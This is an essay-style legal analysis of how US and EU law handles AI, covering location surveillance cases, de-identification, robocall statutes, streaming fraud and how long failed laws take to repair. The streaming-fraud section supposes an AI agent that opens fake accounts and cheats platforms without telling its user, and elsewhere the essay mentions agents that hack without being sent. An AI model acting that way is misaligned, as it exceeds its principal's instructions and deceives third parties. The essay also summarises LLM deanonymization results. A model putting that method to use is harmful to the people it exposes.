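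Alito (2012), in *United States v. Jones*, agreed with the result but thought that attaching the GPS device to the car was trivial. He wrote that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant watching would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation. People therefore reasonably expected not to be watched that way. Alito concluded that long-term GPS monitoring is a search when police are investigating most offences, but that following a car for a short time is not.

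In 2014, Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that secretly following a suspect with a team of cars cost about $275 an hour, while tracking a car with a GPS device for 28 days cost about 36 cents an hour. They suggested that a technique at least ten times cheaper than the one it replaces should count as a search. Courts have not adopted the formula, but it shows how directly Alito's reasoning depends on cost.

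In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted this point in a majority opinion. Investigators of a series of robberies had obtained 12,898 records of Timothy Carpenter's phone's location over 127 days, using a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, since the phone companies already had the records, but the Court refused to extend the doctrine to them. It quoted Alito on how difficult and costly surveillance used to be, and observed that the government could now search the companies' records "at practically no expense". It added that the police could look back over five years of anybody's movements without having suspected them at the time.

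The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they got a warrant ordering Google to list the phones within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Google sent anonymous data on 19 users, the police narrowed these to nine and then to three, and Google named the three, including Okello Chatrie. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The increase is a rough measure of how much more often police search a neighbourhood when they can fill in a form instead of knocking on every door.

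The government argued that obtaining two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The Court disagreed, six to three, and held that the police conduct a search when they obtain even a short record of a phone's location. Alito dissented, partly because the period was short, consistent with what he had written in 2012. The majority didn't decide whether the warrant was valid. Google has since moved these location records onto users' devices, but NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that many other apps still collect locations, including the Starbucks app.

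### Restoring the balance

The legal scholar Orin Kerr named this pattern equilibrium-adjustment in 2011. On his theory, when technology upsets the balance between the police and the people they investigate, judges change the rules to roughly restore it. If a new tool makes evidence much easier to gather, judges repair the lost constraint by demanding more of the police, and if it mainly helps criminals, they demand less. In 1925, for example, the Supreme Court let officers search cars without a warrant because a bootlegger could drive away while they got one.

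Critics object that the balance point moves, because the Katz test depends on people's expectations and people get used to being watched. A doorbell camera or a number-plate reader takes away too little privacy to provoke a lawsuit. Once people are used to it, judges measure the next device against lower expectations, so a long series of small losses never triggers an adjustment. Alito conceded much of this in Jones, writing that the public may come to accept a loss of privacy as inevitable.

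The objection is strong, though the recent cases partly answer it. In Carpenter the justices took their baseline from what the police could do before the digital age rather than from what phone users now put up with. In Chatrie they refused to exempt small intrusions. But Carpenter also left "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras" alone. A camera on a shop wall does little harm partly because nobody has time to watch most of what it records. Facial recognition software can go through the recordings from every camera in a city and list where each person went. The police could then have something close to the 127 days of location records in Carpenter without asking a phone company.

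### Data the government can buy

In Carpenter and Chatrie, the police compelled companies to hand over data, but governments can also buy it. Many phone apps collect users' locations, which brokers then sell. Alston and Carugati argue in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* that the state increasingly gets around legal limits on surveillance by buying data.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether buying location data is a search. Chatrie helps both sides. If people reasonably expect privacy in their phones' locations, it is hard to see why paying for the records should matter. But the majority wrote that police intrude "when they demand the information", and a buyer demands nothing from a willing seller. The Defense Intelligence Agency took the second view in 2021, when it told a senator's office that it did not read Carpenter as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. It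 said its staff had received permission to search the American part of its location database five times in two and a half years. Carpenter expressly left open how the Fourth Amendment applies to collection for national security.

The Stored Communications Act bars phone and internet companies from selling customers' records to the government, but it does not clearly cover a broker that got similar data from a weather app. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not.

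Courts have usually treated the collection of information as the search, and left officials to decide what to do with the data once they have it. This was reasonable when somebody had to read the files. One exception is a ruling unsealed in January 2025, in which a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI should have had a warrant to look for an American's messages among those the government had lawfully collected while spying on foreigners. The Privacy Act of 1974 grew out of worry about government data banks, but it mainly limits how agencies disclose records, and it has many exceptions.

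Each purchased record may be harmless on its own. A broker's file might show that a phone spent Tuesday evening at a certain address, and a public web page might show that a political group meets there on Tuesdays. An analyst could always have combined these records, but nobody would have paid analysts to do it for a whole country. A language model can do it for everyone in the file and summarise the results.

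### Anthropic and the Pentagon

This possibility was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human control, while the department demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose.

In a public statement in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that if mass domestic surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. He gave the example of the government buying records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and said AI could assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he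 called illegal, and only wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes.

Both men may have been sincere, because they seem to have meant different things by mass surveillance. Tapping everybody's phone without a warrant is plainly illegal, but buying everybody's location records and using a model to sort them is not plainly illegal, so a promise to stay within the law does not exclude it. Amodei was therefore right about the law. The department had a better case on who should decide, since a software supplier is an odd choice to set the limits of government surveillance. Alito thought in 2012 that legislatures were best placed to set such limits, but Congress had not set this one.

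The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under that ruling, the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not tell its contractors to avoid unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms and do not settle what it may do with purchased data.

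### Taking the names out

Many privacy rules stop applying once the names are removed. Under the US health privacy rule, a hospital may share records freely if it removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, exact dates and most of the postcode, and does not actually know that what remains could identify the patient. It may also share them if an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small.

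The list was a sensible response to a known way of identifying people. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had estimated that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans, and the list removes most of the first two. It presupposes that linking the remaining details to a person is too hard to be worth doing. A doctor's note might record that the patient coaches a school rowing team and fell off a ladder while repairing a bakery's sign. The list also covers any other unique characteristic, but neither detail is unique by itself. Someone who read the local news might recognise the patient, but until recently nobody could identify patients this way across a million notes.

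In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this work language models can do. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose identities were known because their profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and account names. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and nearly always declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

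The second test was closer to a mass search. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model wrote a short biography from each account, software picked the 100 biographies most similar to each profile, and stronger models chose the best match or none. When the researchers set the confidence cutoff so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, the method found 45% of the people. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

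These figures probably overstate the danger to people who are trying to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who links to their LinkedIn page is making little effort to do so. In the second test, there was also always a match to find. In another experiment, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match each user's sets. They matched only 2.8% of users at the same 99% standard, but people who wrote more were easier to find. Among users who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both sets, the method matched 48%, though at a looser standard of 90%.

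Anthropic had also published interviews with scientists, redacted to protect the participants. The agent tried to identify the scientists in 33 of these interviews and named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could check only by hand.

Nobody in this study tried to identify patients. Health records usually contain less about a person's hobbies and opinions than years of online comments, and an attacker would first have to get hold of them. Still, doctors' notes are also free text, and Lermen and colleagues found that the models rely on the same clues a skilled investigator would. The cost of an investigator's work protected people, and the models reduce that cost.

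The preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats data as personal if someone could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used". That depends on the cost and time involved and the technology available, so when identification becomes cheap, anonymous data can become personal without any change in the law. In 2025 the EU's highest court added that the same coded data may be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people behind it.

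The EU test adapts better to new technology but is harder to follow. An American hospital can check 18 items, while a European one has to guess what strangers might do with a language model next year. Neither approach lets a hospital recall a file that thousands of people downloaded in 2015. Instead of checking the 18 items, American hospitals can use an expert's certificate, which also allows for new technology if the expert reassesses the data.

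### Catching everyone

Officials also enforce rules by watching, and many petty rules depend on their usually not bothering. Suppose a driver goes slightly over the speed limit once a day, 300 days a year, and gets a $200 ticket every three years. Speeding costs him about $67 a year. If a machine detects every breach, the same habit costs him $60,000 a year. Nobody who set the fine meant it to cost commuters that much. In the cost model, conviction is now certain, but the penalty still suits a tiny chance of conviction.

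In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues reported an experiment in automated speed enforcement. They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that compared it with the speed limits and issued tickets. They told some to follow the letter of the law and others its intent. Although all the programs used the same data, their results ranged from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

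Part of the disagreement was about tolerance, since a police officer would ignore one mile an hour over the limit and a program does so only if it is programmed to. The programmers also had to decide when one offence ends and the next begins, because a sensor records a speeding driver without stopping him. Traffic law seldom needed to settle this, because an officer who caught a speeding driver pulled him over, which ended the offence.

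Hartzog, Shay and their colleagues later argued that lawmakers should deliberately keep some inefficiency in automated enforcement. That is reasonable for rules that everyone breaks a little, but occasional enforcement lets officers choose whom to stop, and they do not always choose fairly. A small, certain fine may also deter dangerous driving better than a large, unlikely one. The simplest fix is to change the penalty when the chance of detection changes. New York City's speed-camera fine is $50, well below the usual cost of a police officer's ticket, and applies only to drivers more than ten miles an hour over the limit.

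## When do old laws cover AI without being changed?

Most existing laws still work when AI is involved. A man who poisons his aunt on a chatbot's advice is as guilty of murder as one who got the method from a library book, and a tenant who fakes a payslip with an image generator commits the same fraud as one who uses scissors and a photocopier. Such cases get less attention than the failures because they raise no legal difficulty. Some scholars argue that general law can handle nearly everything AI does, and that lawmakers who try to help will mostly do damage.

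### The case for doing less

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued that students should learn the law of the internet by studying general legal rules. He compared it to the law of the horse. Many court cases concern people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, but he thought a course on those cases would teach very little, because a student needs to understand sales, licences and injuries in general. He also warned that legislators often make mistakes, especially about fast-moving technology.

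Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes a similar view of AI and begins with elevators. In the first elevator accident cases, judges applied the ordinary rule that builders must take reasonable care. Legislators then added their own rules. Many states forbade anyone under 18 to operate an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. These rules look silly now, but other early statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which still seem worthwhile.

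He argues mainly that lawmakers have to guess how a technology will develop, with help from the largest companies, which have the most to gain, and that statutes are hard to repeal once passed. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, a shorter piece for Lawfare, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) call early technology-specific laws brittle. They point to bills in California and New York that identified the biggest AI models by the computing power used to train them. These thresholds presuppose that only a few giant models will ever need that much computing, but Dickinson and Frazier expect many more models than intended to exceed them, if they haven't already.

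On this view, judges do better because they settle one dispute at a time, after the facts are in. Dickinson's best example is defamation. Chatbots sometimes falsely accuse real people of crimes, as when ChatGPT said an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law has never required a human author. In 1983 a Georgia court upheld libel liability over a telephone directory that printed a repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". Liability depends on whether the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault.

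Existing defamation law works for private individuals, who usually have to prove only carelessness. American politicians and celebrities must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. When a model composes a sentence for one reader, nobody at the company has seen it, so nobody there can have known it was false or doubted it. Dickinson argues that the company becomes liable if it keeps publishing the statement after being told it is false, but this leaves public figures without a claim for anything that happened before the complaint. Hacking law has the same weakness, because a prosecutor has to find a human intention behind something no human decided to do.

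### Negligence

Negligence law can cover AI without being changed, because a court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia applied it to a chatbot without apparent difficulty. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused him the discount and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay him several hundred dollars.

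The harder cases are those in which nobody can find the carelessness. Dickinson imagines a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The cause might be the code, the training data or an odd interaction between systems. He lists several things a court could do:

- leave the loss with the victim and rely on insurance;
- hold the maker liable without proof of fault, as courts already do for some defective products;
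- presume carelessness from the accident itself, as an English court did in 1863 when a barrel of flour fell from a window onto a passer-by.

Courts can sometimes presume carelessness from the accident itself, and this has worked for software at least once. In 2013 a federal judge let a suit over Toyotas that sped up by themselves continue, although the plaintiff's expert could not identify the bug. But the presumption applies only to accidents that ordinarily happen because somebody was careless. We know that is true of falling barrels, but we don't yet know whether it is true of accidents caused by neural networks.

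Dickinson also mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone doing the same task, human or AI. Suppose human drivers cause 4 accidents per million miles, AI drivers cause 1, and the average is weighted by miles driven. When humans drive 90% of the miles, the average is 3.7, so an AI that causes 3.5 accidents per million miles counts as reasonable, though it is much worse than other AI drivers. When AI drives 90% of the miles, the average is 1.3 and the same system fails. The standard gets stricter as the technology spreads, without new legislation.

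Not all these options are really part of existing law. If a court stops requiring proof of fault, it has changed the law, and the victim of the earlier crash may have got nothing. Dickinson and his opponents therefore disagree partly about who should change the law, rather than whether anyone must.

### Two clauses about robocalls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 is a better test, because one Congress wrote several rules about the same nuisance in different words. One clause forbids most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed. Another forbids using an automatic dialling system to call mobile phones and certain other numbers without consent.

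In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to stay at home during the state's primary. The following month the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's restrictions on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. The Act does not define "artificial", but the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) reasons that a cloned voice is artificial because "a person is not speaking" the message. No commenter disagreed. The ruling does not ban AI calls but requires consent for them, even if the AI converses as well as a live agent.

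In 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, that trial judges need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that this changes nothing for AI voices, because the word "artificial" covers them even without the FCC's reading. That seems right. The word "prerecorded" alone might not have covered an AI that generates its answers during the call, because such an AI is not playing a recording.

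The dialling clause did worse. Congress defined the forbidden equipment as a machine that could store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. In 1991 such machines rang hospitals and emergency lines by chance and could tie up every line in an office by calling consecutive numbers. Companies later collected lists of real numbers, which are far more useful for most purposes.

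Noah Duguid had no Facebook account, but Facebook kept texting him that someone had logged in to his account. Its system sent these texts automatically to stored numbers. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the system was not an autodialer under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act because it did not use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers. Duguid argued that such generators were becoming obsolete, and the Court replied that it could not rewrite the Act to keep up with technology.

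The two clauses only partly overlap. National Law Review describes a case about calls to home telephones in which the defendant said its platform was not an automatic dialling system. The court said this made no difference to a claim about artificial voices. A company that dials from a list therefore falls outside the automatic-dialling clause, but still needs consent if it uses an artificial voice.

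A third provision of the Act lets people on the national do-not-call list sue over unwanted calls. Courts assumed for decades that texts counted as calls, but in July 2026 the Seventh Circuit held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that they don't. Eichhorn and Desilme (2026), in *Federal Appeals Court Holds Texts Are Not "Telephone Calls" Under Section 227(c)(5)*, explain that "telephone call" meant a call with sound in 1991, a year before the first text message. Neighbouring paragraphs of the same section refer instead to a "telephone solicitation", which the Act defines to include a "call or message", and that wording might have saved the claim.

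The wording of the voice clause also leaves some questions open. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, about a text with a video attached. *You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback* (Backman and Taub, 2026) reports that the court applied the clause only to calls that begin with the recorded voice, because Congress wanted to spare people from picking up the phone and hearing a robot. If other judges extend this reading to AI, a company could avoid the clause by paying someone to say hello before handing over to the machine. The court also held that texts are "calls" under the parts of the Act it was applying, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). The word "call" has therefore fit new technology well in one provision and badly in another.

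Officials can also make exceptions to a law without changing its wording. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a petition from the Club for Growth, a political advocacy group, to allow political calls to mobile phones without consent, including calls in AI voices. The FCC asked for public comments on the petition in September.

### Songs for bots

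Michael Smith of North Carolina used AI to make hundreds of thousands of songs and used thousands of fake accounts to play them. Streaming services pay royalties according to how often people play a track. According to The Washington Times (2026), he needed so many songs because the platforms would have noticed one song with an enormous number of plays. Bots had long been able to play songs, but AI supplied enough music to hide the bots by spreading their plays across many tracks.

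Prosecutors charged him in 2024 with wire fraud and money laundering. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to five years in prison, and agreed to give up more than $8 million (Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*). A judge sentenced him in October to 18 months. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, reports that prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) calls the scheme "Super Intelligence-Assisted", which is an exaggeration.

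Wire fraud requires a scheme to cheat someone out of money or property, and the law applies even if the scheme uses AI-generated music. Smith's case supports Dickinson's claim that "fraud is still fraud", but only up to a point. His crime was faking the listeners, and the songs themselves were lawful. If real people had left the same songs playing while they slept, other musicians would have lost royalties in much the same way, but nobody would have committed fraud. So the old statute covers the deception but does nothing about the volume of music, which used to be limited by the need for someone to write and record it.

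Smith also planned the fraud himself. Suppose he had told an AI agent to increase his royalties, and the agent had opened the fake accounts without telling him. A prosecutor would then have to prove that he intended to deceive the platforms. Wire fraud law works well when a person uses AI as a tool, but it works no better than hacking law when an agent cheats without being told to.

### Contracts between programs

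The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a counterexample to Dickinson and Frazier's warning about early, technology-specific laws. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, finished the Act in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. Contract law traditionally depends on an agreement between people, but by the 1990s a supermarket's computer could order milk from a dairy's computer without anyone knowing. The Act provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms.

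The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts "without review or action by an individual". An AI agent that orders toilet paper fits this definition as well as a supermarket's ordering computer does. Unusually, the drafters stated the factual assumption behind their definition and addressed what should happen if it fails. They explained in their official comment that the Act assumes programs stay within their preset instructions, but that AI might one day produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", in which case courts could read the definition to match.

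The Act lets people get out of a deal in some circumstances if they make a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 lamps instead of 10, and the program gave them no chance to correct it. It doesn't give the same relief to a customer whose own agent mistakenly orders 100 lamps. That customer has to rely on the general law of mistake or the shop's returns policy.

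### Wordings that last and wordings that fail

The table sets these laws beside some of the earlier failures.

| Law | Deciding words | What the words describe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | reasonable care | conduct | covers chatbots and driverless cars |
| Wire fraud | scheme to defraud | a wrong | covered Smith's bots |
| Robocall Act, voice clause | "artificial" voice | the absence of a human speaker | covers AI voices |
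| Electronic Transactions Act | "electronic agent" | a program acting without review | covers AI agents |
| Robocall Act, dialling clause | "random or sequential number generator" | a device | gap for stored lists |
| Robocall Act, do-not-call claim | "telephone call" | a medium | gap for texts in the Seventh Circuit |
| Wiretap law of 1968 | "aural acquisition" | a way of listening | gap for text until 1986 |
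| Hacking law | "intentionally accesses" | a person's state of mind | gap for agents that nobody sent |

Laws that describe a harm or a function seem to last longer than laws that describe an actor, a device or a medium. The evidence is thin because there are only eight laws, they are not a random sample, and it is easy to sort words into categories once you know how the cases came out. For example, "artificial voice" could also count as a medium. The robocall Act provides the best support, since the same legislators were dealing with the same problem in the same year. In that Act, "artificial" lasted and the number generator wording did not, and "call or message" is safer than "telephone call".

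Whether a law names a particular actor or technology doesn't always determine whether it covers AI. The Electronic Transactions Act names an actor and still covers AI. The wire fraud statute names its media (wire, radio and television) and still applies because internet traffic counts as wire communication. Hacking law names no device, but it fails to cover AI because it assumes a human intruder. The Copyright Act of 1976 similarly assumes a human author. It protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", but that phrase doesn't help when a program writes the work itself.

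Some statutory words describe what lawmakers cared about, while others describe something that merely came with it at the time. Congress objected to machines that called people in bulk, not to number generators as such, but in 1991 a number generator was a good sign of such a machine. The word "artificial" described the nuisance itself, a call from a voice with nobody behind it, so it didn't depend on how the machine worked. The word "aural" was more like the number generator, because listening was a good sign of eavesdropping only until people began to type their messages.

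Whether an old law covers AI also depends on the branch of law. Virginia's judges would not extend larceny to Charles Lund's use of computer time, although larceny is a common-law crime and Dickinson trusts the common law to adapt. In 2007, New York's highest court did extend conversion, the civil claim for taking someone's property, to electronic records. Both cases involved an old rule about physical objects and a new kind of property, but only the Virginia court was deciding whether to make someone a criminal. Dickinson's examples come mostly from civil law, where judges are free to extend old rules this way, but most of the gaps in the table are in statutes, which judges have much less freedom to extend.

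### What broad words cost

Lawmakers could avoid most gaps by writing every law as broadly as negligence law, but such laws could also prohibit ordinary conduct. In Duguid's case, the broader reading would have covered any equipment that can store and dial phone numbers. The Supreme Court noted that this includes practically every smartphone, so ordinary people could have broken the law by texting a friend who hadn't agreed to be texted.

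The voice clause already has this problem to a small degree. A man who has lost his voice to motor neurone disease might speak through software that imitates it, and ring a neighbour's mobile about a hedge using a number that another neighbour gave him. On the FCC's reasoning the call may be unlawful, because a machine produces the voice and the neighbour never consented. Presumably nobody would sue him, but he would be relying on their good sense rather than on the wording of the law.

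Dickinson's own case study, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is an example of this drawback, though he presents it as a warning against legislating about new technology. Congress used general words for what it thought was a narrow problem. Once every office had computers, ordinary employees risked liability under that wording until the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren*. The dissenting justices objected that the majority had used today's habits to decide what Congress meant in the 1980s.

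Broad words also make it harder to know what is forbidden. From 1995 Montana had no daytime speed limit for cars on its open highways, only a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck the rule down in the case of a man stopped at 85 miles an hour, because drivers could not tell from its wording which speeds were illegal. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argues that a precise rule costs more to write, because someone must work out the answers in advance, while a broad standard costs more to apply, because people pay for advice and judges decide each case afterwards.

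Vague wording also gives more power to whoever enforces the law. Dickinson worries about officials who pick the person first and find the offence later, which a vague criminal statute makes easier. He and Frazier answer that most of the common law is enforced by private plaintiffs, who have to show a real loss. That is a fair reply for negligence and defamation, but not for crimes, which officials prosecute. A vague word that does little harm in a civil suit can therefore be dangerous in a criminal code.

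## Who repairs a law whose presupposition has failed, and how long does it take?

Courts, agencies and legislatures can all repair a law whose factual presupposition has failed. Legislatures have the most freedom because they can change the words, but they are the easiest to block. A repair can take anywhere from two days to several decades.

### Two days in Massachusetts

In August 2010, passengers on a Boston trolley reported Michael Robertson for pointing his phone's camera up women's skirts. The next day, the transit police sent a decoy officer in a dress and arrested him after he filmed her for about a minute. Prosecutors charged him under a 2004 law against secretly photographing a person "who is nude or partially nude" where that person could reasonably expect not to be photographed.

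In *Commonwealth vs. Michael Robertson* (2014), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled that a law on photographing "a person who is" partially nude did not cover photographs taken under a woman's skirt on a trolley. The prosecution argued that such a photograph itself exposes the woman. The judges answered that the quoted words describe the person, not the picture, and that a woman wearing a skirt is dressed. They thought it "eminently reasonable" for her to expect that nobody would photograph her that way, but found that the law did not address this.

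The drafters had thought about phones, since the law's definition of electronic surveillance mentions cellular devices. But they had assumed that a voyeur has to catch somebody undressed, as a man looking through a window does. A man with a small camera can hold it below a hem instead. Congress avoided the mistake that same year by passing a voyeurism law for federal property that also covers people in their underwear.

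The court ruled on Wednesday 5 March 2014, and that day the Suffolk County District Attorney (2014) urged lawmakers to revise the law. They passed a bill on Thursday, according to the ABA Journal, and the governor signed it on Friday. The new law forbids secretly photographing the intimate parts of a person "under or around the person's clothing", whether or not underwear covers them. It could not be used against Robertson, because a new criminal law applies only to later conduct.

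The hasty drafting did no obvious harm. A man who had filmed two teenage girls under their sundresses on the Nantucket ferry argued that the new wording did not work in public places, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017 (FindLaw's *Commonwealth v. Valdeir Aguiar Do Nascimento*). The new wording also has a presupposition, because it still requires somebody to photograph, film or electronically watch the victim, and a program that invents a naked body under a photographed raincoat does none of these.

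### What judges can do

The Massachusetts judges could have stretched the word "nude", but in a criminal case that would have punished Robertson under a rule nobody had announced. Judges have more freedom to change rules that judges made. *Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026) describes how they changed accident law to suit the railways. Businesses had been liable for any harm they caused, and judges began to ask instead whether they had taken reasonable care. The common law took decades to adjust to railways and assembly lines. Thompson, an economist, thinks it could adjust to driverless cars in a decade or less, because judges can change a rule only when somebody brings a case, and AI makes cases cheaper to fight.

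The argument depends on how people decide whether to settle. Suppose a delivery robot injures a woman, who sues for $100,000. She thinks she has a 60% chance of winning, while the company puts it at 45%. If a trial would cost each side $20,000, she will accept anything above $40,000 and the company will pay up to $65,000, so they can settle. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000 each, she wants at least $55,000, the company will pay at most $50,000, and they go to trial.

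Thompson admits that overloaded courts may respond by raising fees or making it harder to sue. Cheaper lawsuits also do not add judges to the appeals courts, which set most precedents. Faster change would help mainly with judge-made law, while most of the gaps AI is opening are in statutes.

### Agencies after Loper Bright

If Congress has told an agency to fill in the details of a law, the agency can change them without waiting for a lawsuit. The US health department could add to the 18 identifiers that hospitals must remove from records, though it has left the list essentially unchanged for more than twenty years.

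An agency has to work with the words Congress chose. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the agency had previously read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find the agency's view persuasive, and they must still respect any power that Congress has clearly given the agency.

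The rules on internet providers show how courts now settle questions that agencies used to decide. A 1996 statute regulates "telecommunications" services more strictly than "information" services, but doesn't make clear which category covers broadband. The FCC first put broadband in the lenient category, moved it to the strict one in 2015, moved it back in 2017 and returned it to the strict one in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court, citing *Loper Bright*, decided the question itself and ruled against the FCC. The decision ended a series of reversals that served nobody very well. But if judges fix the meaning of an old word, an agency can't give it a new one when the facts change.

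At oral argument in *Loper Bright*, Justice Kagan used AI as an example, saying that Congress would know it was leaving gaps in any law on the subject because it can hardly see a week ahead. The FCC ruled on AI voices less than three weeks after the fake Biden call, a speed Congress is unlikely to match. But few agencies will have a statutory word as convenient as "artificial" to base such a ruling on.

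### How long repairs have taken

Congress can override the Supreme Court's reading of a statute by amending it, but it now does this much less often. Richard Hasen, a law professor, counted an average of 12 overrides per two-year Congress from 1975 to 1990, fewer than six in the 1990s and fewer than three from 2001 to 2012. The number of cases the Court decided also fell by about half, which explains only part of the decline. Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge, using a broader definition, found more overrides but a similar drop after 1998.

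The table gives the repair times of some older failures. It dates each one from the ruling that made it plain.

| What the law failed to cover | Plain in | Repaired in | By | Time | Who gained from the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen aircraft | 1931 | 1945 | Congress | 14 years | suspects |
| Computer time, Virginia | 1977 | 1978 | state legislature | 1 year | suspects |
| Borrowed passwords, Britain | 1988 | 1990 | Parliament | 2 years | suspects |
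| Software copied for nothing | 1994 | 1997 | Congress | 3 years | suspects |
| Synthetic child abuse imagery | 2002 | 2003, in part | Congress | 1 year | suspects |
| Photographs under clothing, Massachusetts | 2014 | 2014 | state legislature | 2 days | suspects |
| Listening without entering | 1928 | 1967 | Supreme Court | 39 years | police and prosecutors |
| Tapped computer text | 1978 | 1986 | Congress | 8 years | police and prosecutors |
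| Silent video | 1984 | not by Congress | courts, in part | 42 years so far | police and prosecutors |
| Email older than 180 days | 2010 | not by Congress | one appeals court, in part | 16 years so far | police and prosecutors |
| Automatic dialling from lists | 2021 | not yet | nobody | 5 years so far | companies |

These eleven cases are not a random sample, and people tend to remember the failures that led to a new law. The dates also make lawmakers look faster than they were, because the facts had usually changed well before a court said so. For example, men with small cameras were a problem long before 2014.

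### Why some failures last

The clearest pattern, in the last column, is that repairs took longer when the failure helped police and prosecutors. The median repair took a year and a half when suspects gained, but the quickest took eight years when police and prosecutors gained, and Congress has still not dealt with two of those four failures. A prosecutor who loses a case has an office, a way to publicize the loss and a specific defendant to point to, and can ask for new wording immediately, whereas most people whose old emails the government reads never find out. Similarly, a 1991 study by Eskridge found that the federal government was unusually good at persuading Congress to reverse decisions in cases the government had lost.

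This also helps explain why gaps get repaired faster than lost constraints. A gap usually leads to an acquittal and leaves an identifiable victim, whereas no comparable event marks the loss of a constraint such as expensive storage.

Visible victims do not guarantee a repair, however. The rule on old email had victims, and the House voted unanimously to change it. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which investigates financial fraud and cannot get criminal warrants, had pressed for an exception to the bill's warrant requirement, and the bill died in the Senate. The gap in the law on stolen aircraft had no such defenders and still lasted 14 years, perhaps because few aircraft were stolen and states could punish the theft anyway.

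Constitutional limits cause the longest delays only in some cases. Congress could have banned wiretapping by statute the year after *Olmstead*, and in 1934 it partly did, so the Court was only partly responsible for the 39-year delay. But the Constitution also limits bans on abuse imagery of children who don't exist, and Congress cannot remove that limit by passing a statute.

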